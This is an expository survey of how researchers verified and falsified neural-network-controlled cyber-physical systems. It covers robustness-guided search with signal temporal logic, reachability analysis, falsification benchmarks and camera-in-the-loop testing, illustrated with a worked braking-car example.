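# Verification and falsification of neural-network-controlled cyber-physical systems, 2015–2020

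## The control loop, its safety requirements and the field around 2015

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the computers that sense and control it. Examples include cars with automatic braking, aircraft on autopilot, and insulin pumps that set their dose from a glucose sensor. For decades the controller, the part that selects the system's actions, was mostly a formula or program that an engineer had written and could read line by line. In the 2010s, research groups and companies increasingly used neural networks as controllers instead. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples, and no one can check such a function by reading it.

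Verification of a system like this means proving, for a mathematical model of it, that no run violates a stated safety requirement. Falsification means finding a run that violates it. A failed attempt at either one leaves open whether the system is safe. Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers from control theory, software verification and machine learning worked on both tasks for systems containing neural networks.

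### The closed loop

Engineers usually model such a system in three parts, which Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The plant is the physical part, such as the car's body, engine and brakes. The controller is the software that maps measurements to actions. The environment covers whatever the plant and controller don't determine, such as wind, the driver ahead or a patient's meals. Plant and controller models are typically deterministic, and uncertainty is modeled as a range of inputs from the environment that the analysis has to account for.

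The plant obeys a differential equation, x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, a list of numbers such as position and speed; u is the control action, such as a braking force; and x' is the rate at which the state changes. The controller, however, is a computer and works in discrete steps. At each step, a sensor measures the state, the network computes an action from the measurement, and an actuator (a brake, a rudder, a motor) carries it out. In Chen and Sankaranarayanan's model in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the network receives the state x_k at the start of control step k and computes u_k = κ(x_k), where κ stands for the whole network. The plant then runs under u_k until the next step begins. They ignore the network's computation time, which is short.

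The action changes the state, and the new state goes back into the network. If the environment adds no disturbances, the starting state determines the entire run. Because of this feedback, establishing safety requires analyzing the network together with the system it controls. For example, a braking command that is slightly too weak leaves the car a little closer to the obstacle and a little faster than it should be at the next step, and the network may or may not correct for this.

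A neural network in the control loop can serve as the controller or handle perception. As the controller, it takes a few measured values and returns an action. For perception, it takes raw sensor data and returns quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, that a controller, learned or not, then acts on. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, call driving systems of the second type "mediated perception" and those in which one network maps images directly to steering "behavior reflex" systems.

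Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) point out in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that a colour camera image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values. It is also easy to state what a braking controller must achieve but hard to do so for a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a formula over pixels for "there is a pedestrian". In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed avoiding this problem by placing the requirement on the whole vehicle rather than the detector, so that the vehicle must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves.

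### Why engineers wanted networks there

One reason to use neural networks was to save memory. The drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu takes its turn advisories from a precomputed table of scores. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started with a table of over 2 GB, while older flight computers could hold perhaps 120 MB. They trained a network that approximated the table in 2.4 MB. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to shrink the same tables.

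Speed was another reason to use a neural network as the controller. Model predictive control, a standard and well-understood method, plans the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, applies the first one and then plans again. This requires solving an optimisation problem at every control step. In *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) name this computation as the main obstacle to the method's use. Engineers can instead solve the problem in advance for many states and train a network to imitate the optimiser's answers.

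For a linear plant, the imitation can be exact because the optimal control law is piecewise affine, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) showed that a network of ReLU units, each computing max(0, x), can represent such a law without error and run on low-power chips. For nonlinear plants, an error generally remains, and researchers are still studying how to bound it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) belongs to a line of work that fixes an error the control design can tolerate and then certifies that the network stays within it.

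Neural networks were also used for tasks that nobody had a good formula for, especially steering by camera. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with about 250,000 parameters, which the chip maker NVIDIA trained on about 72 hours of human driving to turn the pixels of a front camera into a steering command. A system called ALVINN had already steered a car on public roads with a tiny network in 1989.

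Recordings of good driving were not enough, because a good driver rarely strays and the recordings therefore contain few examples of recovery. Without such examples, small steering errors would add up in the control loop until the car left the road. The team therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

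That demonstration is impressive, but it is weak evidence of safety. In the simulator tests, every departure of more than a metre from the lane centre counted as six seconds of human control, so a score of 98% means one intervention every five minutes. Bojarski and colleagues could not say which parts of their network handled perception and which handled control. They ended by calling for methods to verify the network's robustness.

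### Adversarial examples

By then safety engineers had a specific reason to distrust good average performance. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network f classified correctly. For each image x, they searched for the smallest change r to the pixels such that f(x + r) = l, where l is a chosen wrong label and every pixel of x + r stays in its permitted range. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

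In their results for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, tailored distortions with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, caused errors on all the images. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as strong, caused none, so testing with that noise would not have revealed the problem.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed such examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. If every input to a weighted sum shifts by a tiny amount ε in the worst direction, the total changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large for an image with a million pixels.

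Engineers routinely rely on continuity when they test physical systems. If the brakes work at 50 km/h and at 60, they infer that the brakes will work at 55. Adversarial examples showed that this inference is unreliable for learned components. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to output a chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

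Another group soon showed, however, that these stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the day, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts. A detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, whereas a classifier only labels a picture of one. A misread frame also need not cause a crash, because the camera delivers another frame a moment later and the rest of the loop may absorb the error. Dreossi and colleagues started by asking whether a wrong output can make the entire system fail. The weakness remains. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it in most networks of the type that Bojarski and colleagues used.

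### A braking car

A very small loop is enough to make the vocabulary precise. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Let d be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and let time advance in steps of one second. The dash now marks the value one second later, no longer a rate of change. The plant is

d' = d − v

v' = max(0, v − u)

where u is the braking in m/s² and the maximum keeps the car from rolling backwards. The controller is a network with two neurons. It forms z = 2v − 0.5d and outputs

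u = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 8).

The quantity z is positive when v exceeds d/4, that is, when the car would cover the gap in less than four seconds at its current speed. When z is negative, both neurons output zero and the car coasts. When z is positive, the first neuron's output sets the braking in proportion to z. Once z passes 8, the second neuron cancels any further increase, so the braking always lies between 0 and 8 m/s².

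Start the car 40 m away at 18 m/s, about 65 km/h. Then z = 36 − 20 = 16 and u = 16 − 8 = 8, and one second later the gap is 22 m and the speed 10 m/s. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

| Time (s) | Gap d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | z | Braking u (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 22 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A trace is a record of the system's states over time. The requirement in this example is a gap of at least 5 m, which Dreossi and colleagues also used in their emergency-braking example. A specification states a requirement precisely enough for a program to decide whether any given trace satisfies it. Much of the work on falsification uses specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about real-valued signals over time.

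The smallest STL formulas compare a quantity with a constant, as in d ≥ 5. Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and" and "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ becomes true at some moment between a and b seconds from now and φ is true up to that moment. In practice people mostly use two abbreviations, F ("eventually") and G ("always"). F[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at some moment in the interval. G[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at every moment in the interval, and is equivalent to ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

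The braking requirement over three seconds is G[0,3] (d ≥ 5). The trace satisfies it, since the smallest gap is 10 m. It also satisfies F[0,3] (v ≤ 2). Operators can be nested. For example, G[0,3] (d < 15 → F[0,1] (v ≤ 5)) means that whenever the gap is under 15 m, the speed must be at most 5 m/s at some point in the next second. STL formulas describe single traces, so they can't express averages over many runs. Falsification relies on STL's robustness value, a number that measures how close a trace comes to violating a formula.

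The 3 in the formula is the horizon, the length of time that the analysis covers. If the same run continues, the car creeps forward at 2 m/s. At that speed the network does not brake until the gap is under 8 m, and the next three gaps are 8, 6 and 4 m. The car is too close after six seconds, so G[0,6] (d ≥ 5) is false, and this run, together with its starting state, is a counterexample. Even a correct proof for the first three seconds would have missed it.

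### What verification could do before networks

Research on proofs for such loops, without neural networks, goes back to the early 1990s. It modeled the loops as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. In the usual example, a heated house, the room temperature follows one differential equation while the heater is on and another while it is off, and the system switches between them when the temperature crosses a threshold. The braking car also switches. Each neuron in its network is either active or at zero, and each combination that can occur gives a different linear braking law, so its two neurons yield three laws. A network with a hundred neurons has 2^100 on-off combinations, though some may never occur.

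The central question, called reachability, is whether any run can get from a given set of starting states to a given set of unsafe states within a horizon, which may be infinite. Random simulation is a poor way to find out. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a hybrid system with three variables and four modes 5,000 times, and only six runs entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

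The problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved this even for systems with three variables that move at constant velocity within each region of space and change velocity only at the borders between regions. With two variables, the problem is decidable. A three-variable system of this kind can simulate a computer, with its position as the memory and its border crossings as program steps. An algorithm that always predicted where the system ends up would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

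A small change can make a decidable system undecidable. A system whose only continuous variables are clocks running at the same rate is decidable, but it generally becomes undecidable if even one clock can pause. Polynomial differential equations can be undecidable even without switching. Some cases can still be solved exactly, such as the braking car over three steps, where one can solve each of the finitely many combinations of linear laws.

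For realistic equations of motion, the usual approach is to compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot. If this set contains no unsafe states, the model is safe up to the horizon. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe model safe, but it may well fail to confirm that a safe model is safe. Suppose the smallest gap over all runs is 6 m, but the computed set extends down to 4.5 m. The method then cannot confirm the 5 m requirement, and there is no violating run to find.

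By 2015, reachability analysis worked well for some plants. Tools represented a set of states as a simple shape, such as a box or polytope, and propagated it forward in small time steps. SpaceEx handled linear hybrid systems with hundreds of state variables, and Flow* handled nonlinear systems with tens. These analyses mostly covered finite time horizons, which is less restrictive than it sounds because many failures show up early if at all, and many models are valid only for a limited time.

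To handle an infinite horizon, researchers looked for invariants, sets of states that no run leaves, but finding one often took human insight. Another approach computed the states from which a controller can still avoid danger whatever the disturbance, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The automatic tools also required expertise. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that the choice of time step and other internal settings vastly changes the speed and precision of their own tool, Flow*.

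None of these tools supported neural networks. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan still listed learning-enabled loops among the features that reachability tools did not support, along with lookup tables and predictive models, the two older kinds of controller that engineers were training networks to replace.

Falsification repeatedly simulates a loop like the braking car's, choosing new starting states and inputs based on earlier runs, until some gap falls below 5 m or time runs out. Reachability analysis computes an enclosure of the states that the network and plant together can reach from a whole set of starting states, then checks whether it contains any gap under 5 m. Shielding checks each braking command during the drive and replaces any that would leave the car unable to stop in time, without proving the network itself safe.

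## Falsification: searching simulations for a failure

Engineers need only a simulation of the closed loop to try to falsify a requirement. They do not need the plant's equations or the network's weights, so they could also try tools written around 2010 for ordinary controllers on neural ones.

Random simulation works poorly when failures are rare, because a pass-or-fail result can't be used to decide where to search next. A run passes whether the braking car stops 5.1 m or 30 m from the obstacle. A search can do much better if it takes into account that the 5.1 m run nearly failed.

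### From pass or fail to a number

The robustness value supplies that information. For a given trace, ρ(φ, t) is positive if the trace satisfies the formula φ at time t and negative if it violates φ. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give the rules, which build the value of a long formula from the values of its parts:

- A comparison f > 0 has the value f(t), so d ≥ 5 has the value d(t) − 5.
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
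- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the infimum of ρ(φ, t') over all times t' from t + a to t + b.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the supremum over the same times.
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) is the supremum, over the same times t', of the smaller of two numbers: ρ(ψ, t') and the infimum of ρ(φ, t'') for t'' between t and t'.

With finitely many time steps, as in the braking car example, the infimum and supremum are the smallest and largest values. An "and" requirement is as close to failing as the weaker of its two parts, and an "always" requirement is as close to failing as its condition is at the worst time step.

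The trace from 18 m/s had gaps of 40, 22, 12 and 10 m. These exceed 5 m by 35, 17, 7 and 5, so the robustness value of G[0,3] (d ≥ 5) is the smallest margin, 5. For F[0,3] (v ≤ 2), the values of 2 − v are −16, −8, 0 and 0, so the robustness value is the largest, 0. The trace satisfies this formula but violates F[0,3] (v < 2), which also has a robustness value of 0. Falsification tools therefore count only values below zero as violations.

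To find a bug, a falsification tool searches for a starting state x₀ and input signal u that make ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) as small as possible, where M(x₀, u) is the trace that the simulator returns. Any value below zero indicates a violation, so a successful search can stop well above the true minimum. Concluding that no violation exists would require knowing the true minimum, which the usual search methods can't guarantee they have found.

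### The search loop

The tester first describes every allowed run by a finite list of numbers. The starting state is already such a list. An input signal, such as the position of an accelerator pedal over time, has a value at every instant, so the tester picks a few control points and the tool fills in the rest, for example by holding each value until the next point. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from a yearly competition between falsification tools, describes a benchmark with five cars driving in a row. The tester controls the throttle and brake of the lead car for 100 seconds. If each gets a new value every five seconds, one run is a list of 40 numbers.

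If the control points are too far apart, they can't represent a rapid oscillation that would trigger the failure, but every extra point enlarges the space to search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-layer method by Aerts and colleagues, in which an outer search chooses how finely to divide the time axis and an inner search chooses the values.

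The tool then simulates the run, computes its robustness value, uses the results so far to choose the next list of numbers, and repeats. It stops when the value drops below zero or the budget runs out.

If the car in the braking example always starts 40 m away, the only number to choose is its speed. The requirement is again G[0,3] (d ≥ 5).

| Starting speed (m/s) | Gaps after 0, 1, 2 and 3 s (m) | Robustness value |
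|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40, 24, 16, 12 | 7 |
| 18 | 40, 22, 12, 10 | 5 |
| 19 | 40, 21, 10, 7 | 2 |
| 20 | 40, 20, 8, 4 | −1 |

A tester who saw only pass or fail would see three identical passes and might then find a failure by luck. The values 7, 5 and 2 show that higher speeds bring the system closer to failure, so a search guided by them quickly reaches a speed of 20.

### Choosing the next input

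Such a smooth slope is unusual. Suppose the car must keep a gap of at least 3 m for six seconds, and starting speeds of 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 m/s give robustness values of 1.5, 1, 1.5, 1, −0.5 and 1. From 20 m/s, the network brakes until the car stops with a gap of 4 m, but from 19 m/s it eases off the brakes too early and the gap shrinks to 2.5 m. A search that starts at 16 m/s, moves in steps of 1 m/s and accepts only lower robustness values never leaves 16 m/s, because the values at 15 and 17 m/s are both higher.

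Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the MATLAB toolbox S-TaLiRo (2011), sometimes accepts a step that raises the robustness value. It changes the current input at random and simulates the result. If the value falls, it keeps the new input. If the value rises by Δ, it keeps the new input with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search. At T = 1, it accepts the step from 16 to 17 m/s with probability exp(−0.5), or about 61%, and can then continue to 19 m/s, where the value is lower. At T = 0.1, the probability of accepting that step is below 1%, so the search explores early and settles later.

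Breach, a toolbox from 2010, uses the Nelder–Mead method among others. For n unknown numbers, this method keeps n + 1 candidate inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst one, usually by reflecting it through the middle of the rest. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan also list genetic algorithms, ant colony optimisation and the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of inputs from a probability distribution, fits a new distribution to the few with the lowest robustness, and draws again. Before neural controllers became common, Sankaranarayanan's group used falsification to test an insulin pump controller that had been through outpatient trials.

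All these methods require only one number from each simulation, so they are easy to attach to a company's simulator whose internal state is secret or inaccessible. When each simulation is slow, Bayesian optimisation is often a better choice. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, uses the model to predict a robustness value and an uncertainty for every untried input, and then simulates an input for which a low value is plausible. Corso and colleagues recommend it for simulators that behave randomly even when the inputs stay the same. It works less well when there are many input variables.

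When a method searches over whole runs, the search space grows exponentially with the time horizon, which Corso and colleagues consider the biggest drawback of optimisation methods. Another family of methods builds a run piece by piece. A rapidly exploring random tree, borrowed from robot motion planning, picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached and simulates a short step from there towards the target. The simulator must be able to resume from a stored state, and the user must define "nearest". *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that the right distance is unclear when a state has many variables of different types and scales. Trajectory splicing instead starts from short segments that don't meet and narrows the gaps between them until they form a genuine run.

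Reinforcement learning also searches step by step. A learning program receives the current state and chooses the next disturbance, and training rewards it for bringing the system closer to failure. The program can handle long horizons and random environments, and the simulator only has to reset and step forward, but training may take many simulations and can be brittle. Akazaki and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to falsification in 2018 and, according to Corso and colleagues, minimised −exp(−ρ) instead of ρ. This function is nearly flat for very safe runs and steep near a violation, so the difference between ρ = 30 and ρ = 35 hardly counts.

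### Failures that no controller could prevent

The run from 20 m/s in the table violates the requirement, but no controller with these brakes could have kept the car 5 m away. Even with full braking of 8 m/s² throughout, the speeds are 20, 12, 4 and 0 m/s and the gaps are again 40, 20, 8 and 4 m.

In the run from 18 m/s over six seconds, the car creeps to within 4 m of the obstacle. This run also has a robustness value of −1, but full braking would have stopped the car at 10 m. The robustness value measures how badly a run violates the requirement, not whether another controller would have done better.

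This problem is common in driving and flying. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. A search that can steer the other vehicles without restriction will find such collisions in almost any system, and they do little to help engineers improve the controller. One remedy is to restrict the other vehicles. Corso and colleagues cite a method that penalises disturbances in which other drivers break traffic rules.

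Lee and colleagues instead searched for the most likely failure. Their method, adaptive stress testing, needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as sensor noise or pilots' reactions. At each time step, the search receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it is penalized if the run ends without a failure. Logarithms of probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so among failing runs with independent disturbances, the most probable one has the highest total. For example, a collision that requires two independent events, each with probability 0.01, scores about −9.2, while a collision that requires one event with probability 0.001 scores about −6.9. The second collision scores higher even though its single event is rarer than either of the other two.

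They tested the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, the version for drones. The prototypes came from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was still developing the system. The simulated encounters involved two or three aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

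The simulator combined models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and the search could not access its full state. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising beginning and vary what follows. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of seed sequences and completes each branch with random seeds. It spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well and some on branches it has rarely tried. The team reported the encounters they found to the developers of ACAS X.

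A likely failure can still be unavoidable. If obstacles often appear 40 m ahead of cars travelling at 20 m/s, the 20 m/s run in the table is an example. Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and searches for likely encounters in which the new system fails and an older one does not. Their baseline was the existing collision avoidance system, TCAS. In the braking example, full braking can serve as the baseline. The comparison then excludes the run from 20 m/s, because both controllers fail, and keeps the six-second run from 18 m/s. The choice of baseline limits what the comparison can find, because it also excludes faults that both systems share, even those a third design would have avoided.

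### Poor guidance and slow simulations

A search can only be as good as the number it follows, and the robustness value is sometimes a poor guide. Because "always" takes the minimum over time, the value depends on a single moment and ignores improvements or deteriorations elsewhere. As the inputs change, the worst moment can jump from one time to another, which puts a kink in the function. Researchers have replaced the minimum with smooth approximations, for example

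min(a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ −(1/k) log(exp(−k a₁) + … + exp(−k aₙ)).

For the values 35, 17, 7 and 5 from the braking car and k = 2, the approximation gives 4.99 instead of 5. It has a derivative with respect to the value at each time step, but a search can use these derivatives only if it can also differentiate through the simulation, which it can't do with a black-box simulator.

The robustness value guides the search even less well when a requirement concerns discrete quantities. One benchmark in the competition requires an automatic gearbox that shifts into first gear to stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. The gear is a whole number, so a slightly different throttle position often leaves the robustness value unchanged. The tool ATheNA combines the robustness value with objectives written by an engineer. For two of the four gear requirements, it was set to give the robustness value a weight of zero,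 and the engineer's objectives came from reverse-engineering the model. Reverse-engineering is a sensible way to find bugs, but it gives up the advantage of not having to understand the system.

Signals with different units are also hard to compare. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In a run that peaks at 110 and 4,700, the margins are 10 and 50. The robustness value is the smaller margin, 10, so the search focuses on the speed, although the engine is much closer to its limit in relative terms. Dividing each signal by its range helps if the range is known, but Corso and colleagues note that it is not always known. The tool ForeSee avoids the comparison by using a tree search to choose a part of the formula and then minimising the robustness value of that part alone.

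Simulation can also be slow. The competition allows 1,500 simulations per attempt, and Khandait and colleagues mention industrial models that need hours for a single one. At one hour each, 1,500 simulations take about two months. The usual solution is to learn a faster substitute model from a few real simulations, search for violations on the substitute, and check any violation on the real model. If the violation is spurious, the tool adds the new trace to its data and improves the substitute. ARIsTEO, which is built on S-TaLiRo, works this way.

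Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, applied the idea to neural controllers. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a program made of one or a few linear controllers, which runs much faster. They compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on eight simulated systems that included a self-driving car, a quadcopter and a platoon of eight cars. The controllers had between 440 and 1,200 neurons. Each tool made 50 attempts per system, and the team repeated the experiment ten times.

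PSY-TaLiRo, using simulated annealing, found a violation in 54.5% of its attempts on average, while Synthify found one in every attempt. When Shi and colleagues removed the substitute program from Synthify, its success rate fell to 51.7%, so the substitute accounts for most of the gain. However, they started from 15 published systems and excluded the seven that had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments. The result therefore shows how quickly Synthify finds failures in systems known to have them, but leaves open how it would perform on a controller with very few.

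The experiment also shows that a failed search can be weak evidence of safety. On three of the eight systems, including a lane-keeping controller, PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in 500 attempts. An engineer with only that tool might well have concluded that the lane keeper was safe, but Synthify found violations in every attempt. Any statistical conclusion from a failed search depends on how the search chose its inputs. Part-X, another algorithm in the PSY-TaLiRo toolbox, is meant to support such a conclusion by estimating what share of all allowed inputs violates the requirement. In the 2025 competition, it found no violation of one distance requirement for the five cars, and its 95% upper confidence limit for that share was zero to the three digits printed. FReaK, a rival tool, violated the same requirement in all ten of its runs. The two results are compatible if the violating inputs make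 up a minute part of the space, but the estimate would have falsely reassured anyone who needed to know whether a violation existed.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Seven tools competed in 2025. Each made ten attempts at every requirement it entered, and an independent program rechecked most of the counterexamples. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner because no tool was clearly better than all the others. Some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment, which is one reason the organisers let teams take part with incomplete results.

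In one benchmark, a neural network holds a magnet in the air above a coil. The input is a reference position between 1 and 3 that changes over 40 seconds, and the magnet has to follow it. Whenever the magnet's position is off by more than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must return to within that tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second. In one version of the competition problem, the tools may choose any reference signal whose jumps are at least three seconds apart. In the other, the signal consists of exactly three constant segments. The averages below count only successful attempts.

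| Search method | Free signal: successes | Free signal: mean simulations | Three segments: successes | Three segments: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 of 10 | 38.6 | 10 of 10 | 277.2 |
| ARIsTEO | 4 of 10 | 49.8 | 10 of 10 | 96.0 |
| ATheNA | 10 of 10 | 321.9 | 10 of 10 | 58.0 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 | 115.1 | 10 of 10 | 115.1 |
| FReaK | 10 of 10 | 2.0 | 10 of 10 | 37.2 |
| PSY-TaLiRo | 10 of 10 | 366.9 | 10 of 10 | 75.9 |

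With a free signal, random search needed fewer simulations than four of the five guided tools, probably because such a signal can jump about a dozen times and each jump is another chance for the magnet to miss its deadline. With only three segments there are fewer chances, and all the guided tools beat random search. Raising the tolerance from 3% to 4% makes failures much harder to find. With a free signal and the 4% tolerance, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and PSY-TaLiRo found no failure in ten attempts, while ForeSee succeeded in eight and FReaK in all ten.

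FReaK leads because it fits a linear model to transformed measurements, computes all the states this model can reach, and uses an optimiser to pick the least robust run among them to try on the real system. However, no tool, including FReaK, found a violation of SB2, one of five new benchmarks made of recurrent neural networks. SB2 requires that at every moment of the first 18 seconds, the network's output either be above 90 at that moment or drop below 50 within the next six seconds.

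Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, also learn a model of the system, but theirs is nonlinear. They train a small network to predict how fast the state changes, then search for a short formula that reproduces the network's predictions. Because the formula has exact derivatives, a standard optimal control solver can combine it with a smoothed robustness value to compute the most damaging input. They run that input on the real system, and if it causes no violation, they add the trace to the data and start again.

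On the magnet, with at most ten simulations per attempt, the method found violations of the 3% requirement in all ten attempts, after an average of 3.0 simulations, and of the 4% requirement in all ten, after an average of 2.4. On a third requirement, about how the magnet settles in the first three seconds, it succeeded in six of ten attempts. FReaK succeeded in all ten on that requirement in the 2024 competition, but used more than 160 simulations on average.

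These figures are remarkably low, but they aren't directly comparable with the rival tools' results, which Kötz and colleagues took from the 2024 report. Their own solver could set the reference signal to any value within its bounds. For the 3% and 4% requirements, it could change the reference every 0.2 seconds, whereas the competition's free signals may jump only every three seconds. Their counterexamples for both requirements move the reference so often that the magnet never settles. No controller can make the magnet settle at a target that keeps moving, so some of these violations may be unavoidable, like the braking car's from 20 m/s.

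## Falsification when a camera is in the loop

A falsification tool can handle a few dozen numbers per run, but a single camera image of the size Dreossi and colleagues consider contains 1.8 million. A tool that treated pixels as inputs would have to choose that many numbers for every frame of every run.

Almost all the images a search could choose are coloured noise that no camera on a road would record. The search could stay close to real photographs, as adversarial-example methods do, but it might then return a pattern of pixel changes that no object or lighting could produce. Researchers therefore searched over descriptions of scenes, such as the position of the car ahead and the brightness of the day, and used a program to render the corresponding images.

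### The region of uncertainty

Dreossi and colleagues use the falsification tool Breach to explore the vehicle's starting conditions and a second program to explore the images. To decide which images are worth examining, they first simulate the loop with two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither classifier needs images, so these simulations involve only ordinary inputs such as speed and distance.

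Suppose the braking car's radar measures the gap only up to 15 m. At larger gaps, the car brakes only if a classifier recognises the obstacle in the camera image, and otherwise it coasts. The car starts 40 m from the obstacle, and the requirement is again G[0,3] (d ≥ 5).

| Starting speed (m/s) | Robustness value, classifier always right | Robustness value, classifier always wrong |
|---|---|---|
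| 11 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 9 | −1 |
| 14 | 9 | −7 |
| 18 | 5 | −19 |
| 19 | 2 | −22 |
| 20 | −1 | −25 |

The large negative values arise because the equations don't stop the car at the obstacle, so the gap can fall below zero. At 20 m/s, the car violates the requirement even with a perfect classifier, so this start is a counterexample whatever the images look like. At 11 m/s, the car is safe for three seconds even if the classifier never recognises anything. Among whole-number speeds, the classifier affects whether the car meets the requirement only from 12 to 19 m/s. Dreossi and colleagues call such a set of starts the region of uncertainty. It is U⁺ \ U⁻, where U⁺ is the set of starts that satisfy the requirement with the perfect classifier and U⁻ is the set that satisfy it with the always-wrong one.

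The second program then looks for images that the real network misclassifies, but only among those that match starts in this region. Breach runs the full simulation with each misclassification, because an error inside the region may still be harmless. If the braking car starts at 14 m/s and the classifier misses only the first image, the gaps are 40, 26, 12 and 6 m, and the car meets the requirement. The same error at 18 m/s leaves a gap of 4 m after two seconds. If no misclassification leads to a violation, the tools can revise the region and repeat the process.

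### A small space of scenes

Dreossi and colleagues describe each scene by three numbers between 0 and 1 so that they can search the images. In their main study, the scene is a desert highway with one other car on it. Increasing the first number moves that car from left to right, increasing the second moves it farther away, and increasing the third brightens the image. A program turns any three such numbers into an image, and the classifier either detects a car in it or doesn't.

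The program chooses the points at which to test the classifier using sequences that fill the space more evenly than random sampling does. One of these, the Halton sequence, is built by writing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in base 2, reversing the digits of each number and putting them after a binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, so each new value falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. Each further dimension uses a different prime number as its base. The program then interpolates between the sampled points to predict how the classifier will respond elsewhere.

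Dreossi and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 sampled scenes. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often than AlexNet, which tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training photographs contained few of them. On 300 further scenes, the interpolated map differed from AlexNet's output in 8.67% of cases and from Inception-v3's in 17.33%. The map can therefore help identify scenes to test, but each suspected error has to be checked on the network itself.

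### The emergency braking study

The vehicle was a simulated car with an automatic emergency brake, approaching a stationary car. Its radar had a range of 30 m, and beyond that the classifier had to detect the stationary car. The distance between the cars had to stay above zero for starting speeds up to 40 mph and starting distances up to 60 m.

With AlexNet as the classifier, a simulated car that started at 25 mph, 40 m from a dimly lit car in the middle of the road, had a robustness value of −24.60. This value is the smallest distance to the obstacle, so the simulated car apparently went about 25 m past it. When the simulated car started at 28 mph and 50 m away, the misclassification did not cause a collision and the value was 9.93.

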